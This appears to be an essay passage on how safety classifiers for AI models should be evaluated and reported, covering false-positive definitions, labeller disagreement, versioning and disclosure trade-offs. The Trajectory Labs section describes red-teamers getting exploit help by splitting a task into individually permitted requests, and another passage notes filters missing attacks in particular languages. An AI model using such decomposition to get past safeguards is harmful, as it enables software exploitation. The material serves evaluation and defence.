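NIST's evaluations are more credible than most evaluations of safety classifiers. Hanaoka describes them as independent and repeatable, and developers never see the test photographs. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 card. It is also harder to keep a test hidden from the developer of an online filter, because the tester has to send every prompt to the developer's servers. The developer could record the prompts and train on them, so the tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't do this or new prompts for each test.

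A deployed classifier can also change without notice. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside test of how often the classifier blocked harmless multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. It warns that Anthropic could retune the classifier without changing the model, so a later test might give different rates. The model's name therefore doesn't show which version of the classifier was tested. Developers could fix this by giving the classifier its own version number.

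A bigger difference from face recognition is that a developer's policy partly determines what counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". It acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, but its policy is to block those requests, so they don't count as false positives. Suppose users send 1,000 harmless requests, 50 of them in a forbidden category, and the filter blocks those 50 and five others. The false positive rate is 0.5% by the developer's definition, but the filter blocks 5.5% of harmless requests. An evaluation should report both figures.

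Even with a fixed policy, labellers disagree about borderline cases. Evaluators can report how often the labellers agreed, and recalculate the error rates with the disputed cases counted first as harmful and then as harmless. If a filter's false positive rate is 1% in the first case and 4% in the second, readers should know that the choice of labels matters more than the difference between most competing products.

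Attackers can also get what they want without the classifier making an error. Trajectory Labs, another of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 exploit publicly known software flaws and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that in the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests its policy allows, such as explaining a type of vulnerability. In four of those ten sessions, the testers got a working exploit with help from a weaker model.

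Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce similar results unaided, so these sessions may not have added much risk. But if the classifier was right to allow each request, its false positive and false negative rates would not reflect the success of the attack as a whole. Evaluators therefore need to count completed harmful tasks as well as misclassified requests.

### Objections to detailed reporting

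Developers may worry that detailed figures help attackers. Publishing the threshold reveals little, since attackers usually can't see their scores and already know when the filter has blocked a request. Miss rates by language or type of attack are more sensitive. If a company published the table for the invented filter, attackers would know to write in Hindi. But users and regulators have good reason to know about such a weakness, and attackers can find it by trying a few languages.

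A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish overall error rates, false positive rates for every subgroup and a general description of the weaknesses, but share the detailed miss rates only with auditors until the weaknesses are fixed. The threshold table can list false positive rates without the underlying scores. Anthropic similarly published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and a section on their scope.

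Another concern is privacy, because evaluators need to know who belongs to each group. They need this information only for the test cases, which can come from volunteers, and they can sort text by language or topic without knowing anything about the writer. The risk is greatest when a group is so small that its results could identify someone. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that readers can't tell whether a particular person was in the test. With a common setting (ε = 1), the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That changes an error rate by about 0.14 percentage points in a group of 1,000 people, but by almost six points in a group of 25. The results are therefore least accurate for the small groups that most need protection.

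Buyers need simple ways to compare products, but F1 often fails to distinguish them. OpenAI tested six models on its 2022 moderation set, and three had F1 scores of 82.8% or 82.9%. A better single number would reflect the buyer's intended use. One example is the share of harmful prompts a filter catches in the language where it performs worst, when it flags at most 0.1% of benign prompts. Buyers could rank products by that number and then check the full results for the few they are considering.

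Full reporting costs less than it might seem, because a developer that has already scored and labelled a test set can calculate error rates at other thresholds, or for each language in the set, without collecting more data. The expensive parts are finding enough cases from small groups, paying people to attack the system and labelling live traffic.

A company that buys a filter can also measure its false alarms with little work. Grother and colleagues advise operators of face recognition systems to test their algorithm on their own photographs, and the same advice applies to text. If a filter flags 1% of messages, a random sample of 3,000 messages contains about 30 flagged ones, which one person could review in an afternoon. As long as harmful messages are rare, dividing the number of false alarms by 3,000 gives a good estimate of the false positive rate.

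Measuring misses costs far more, because harmful messages are so rare that the company would have to label a huge random sample to find enough of them. Most buyers will have to rely on the developer's tests for the miss rate, so those are the tests outside auditors most need to check.
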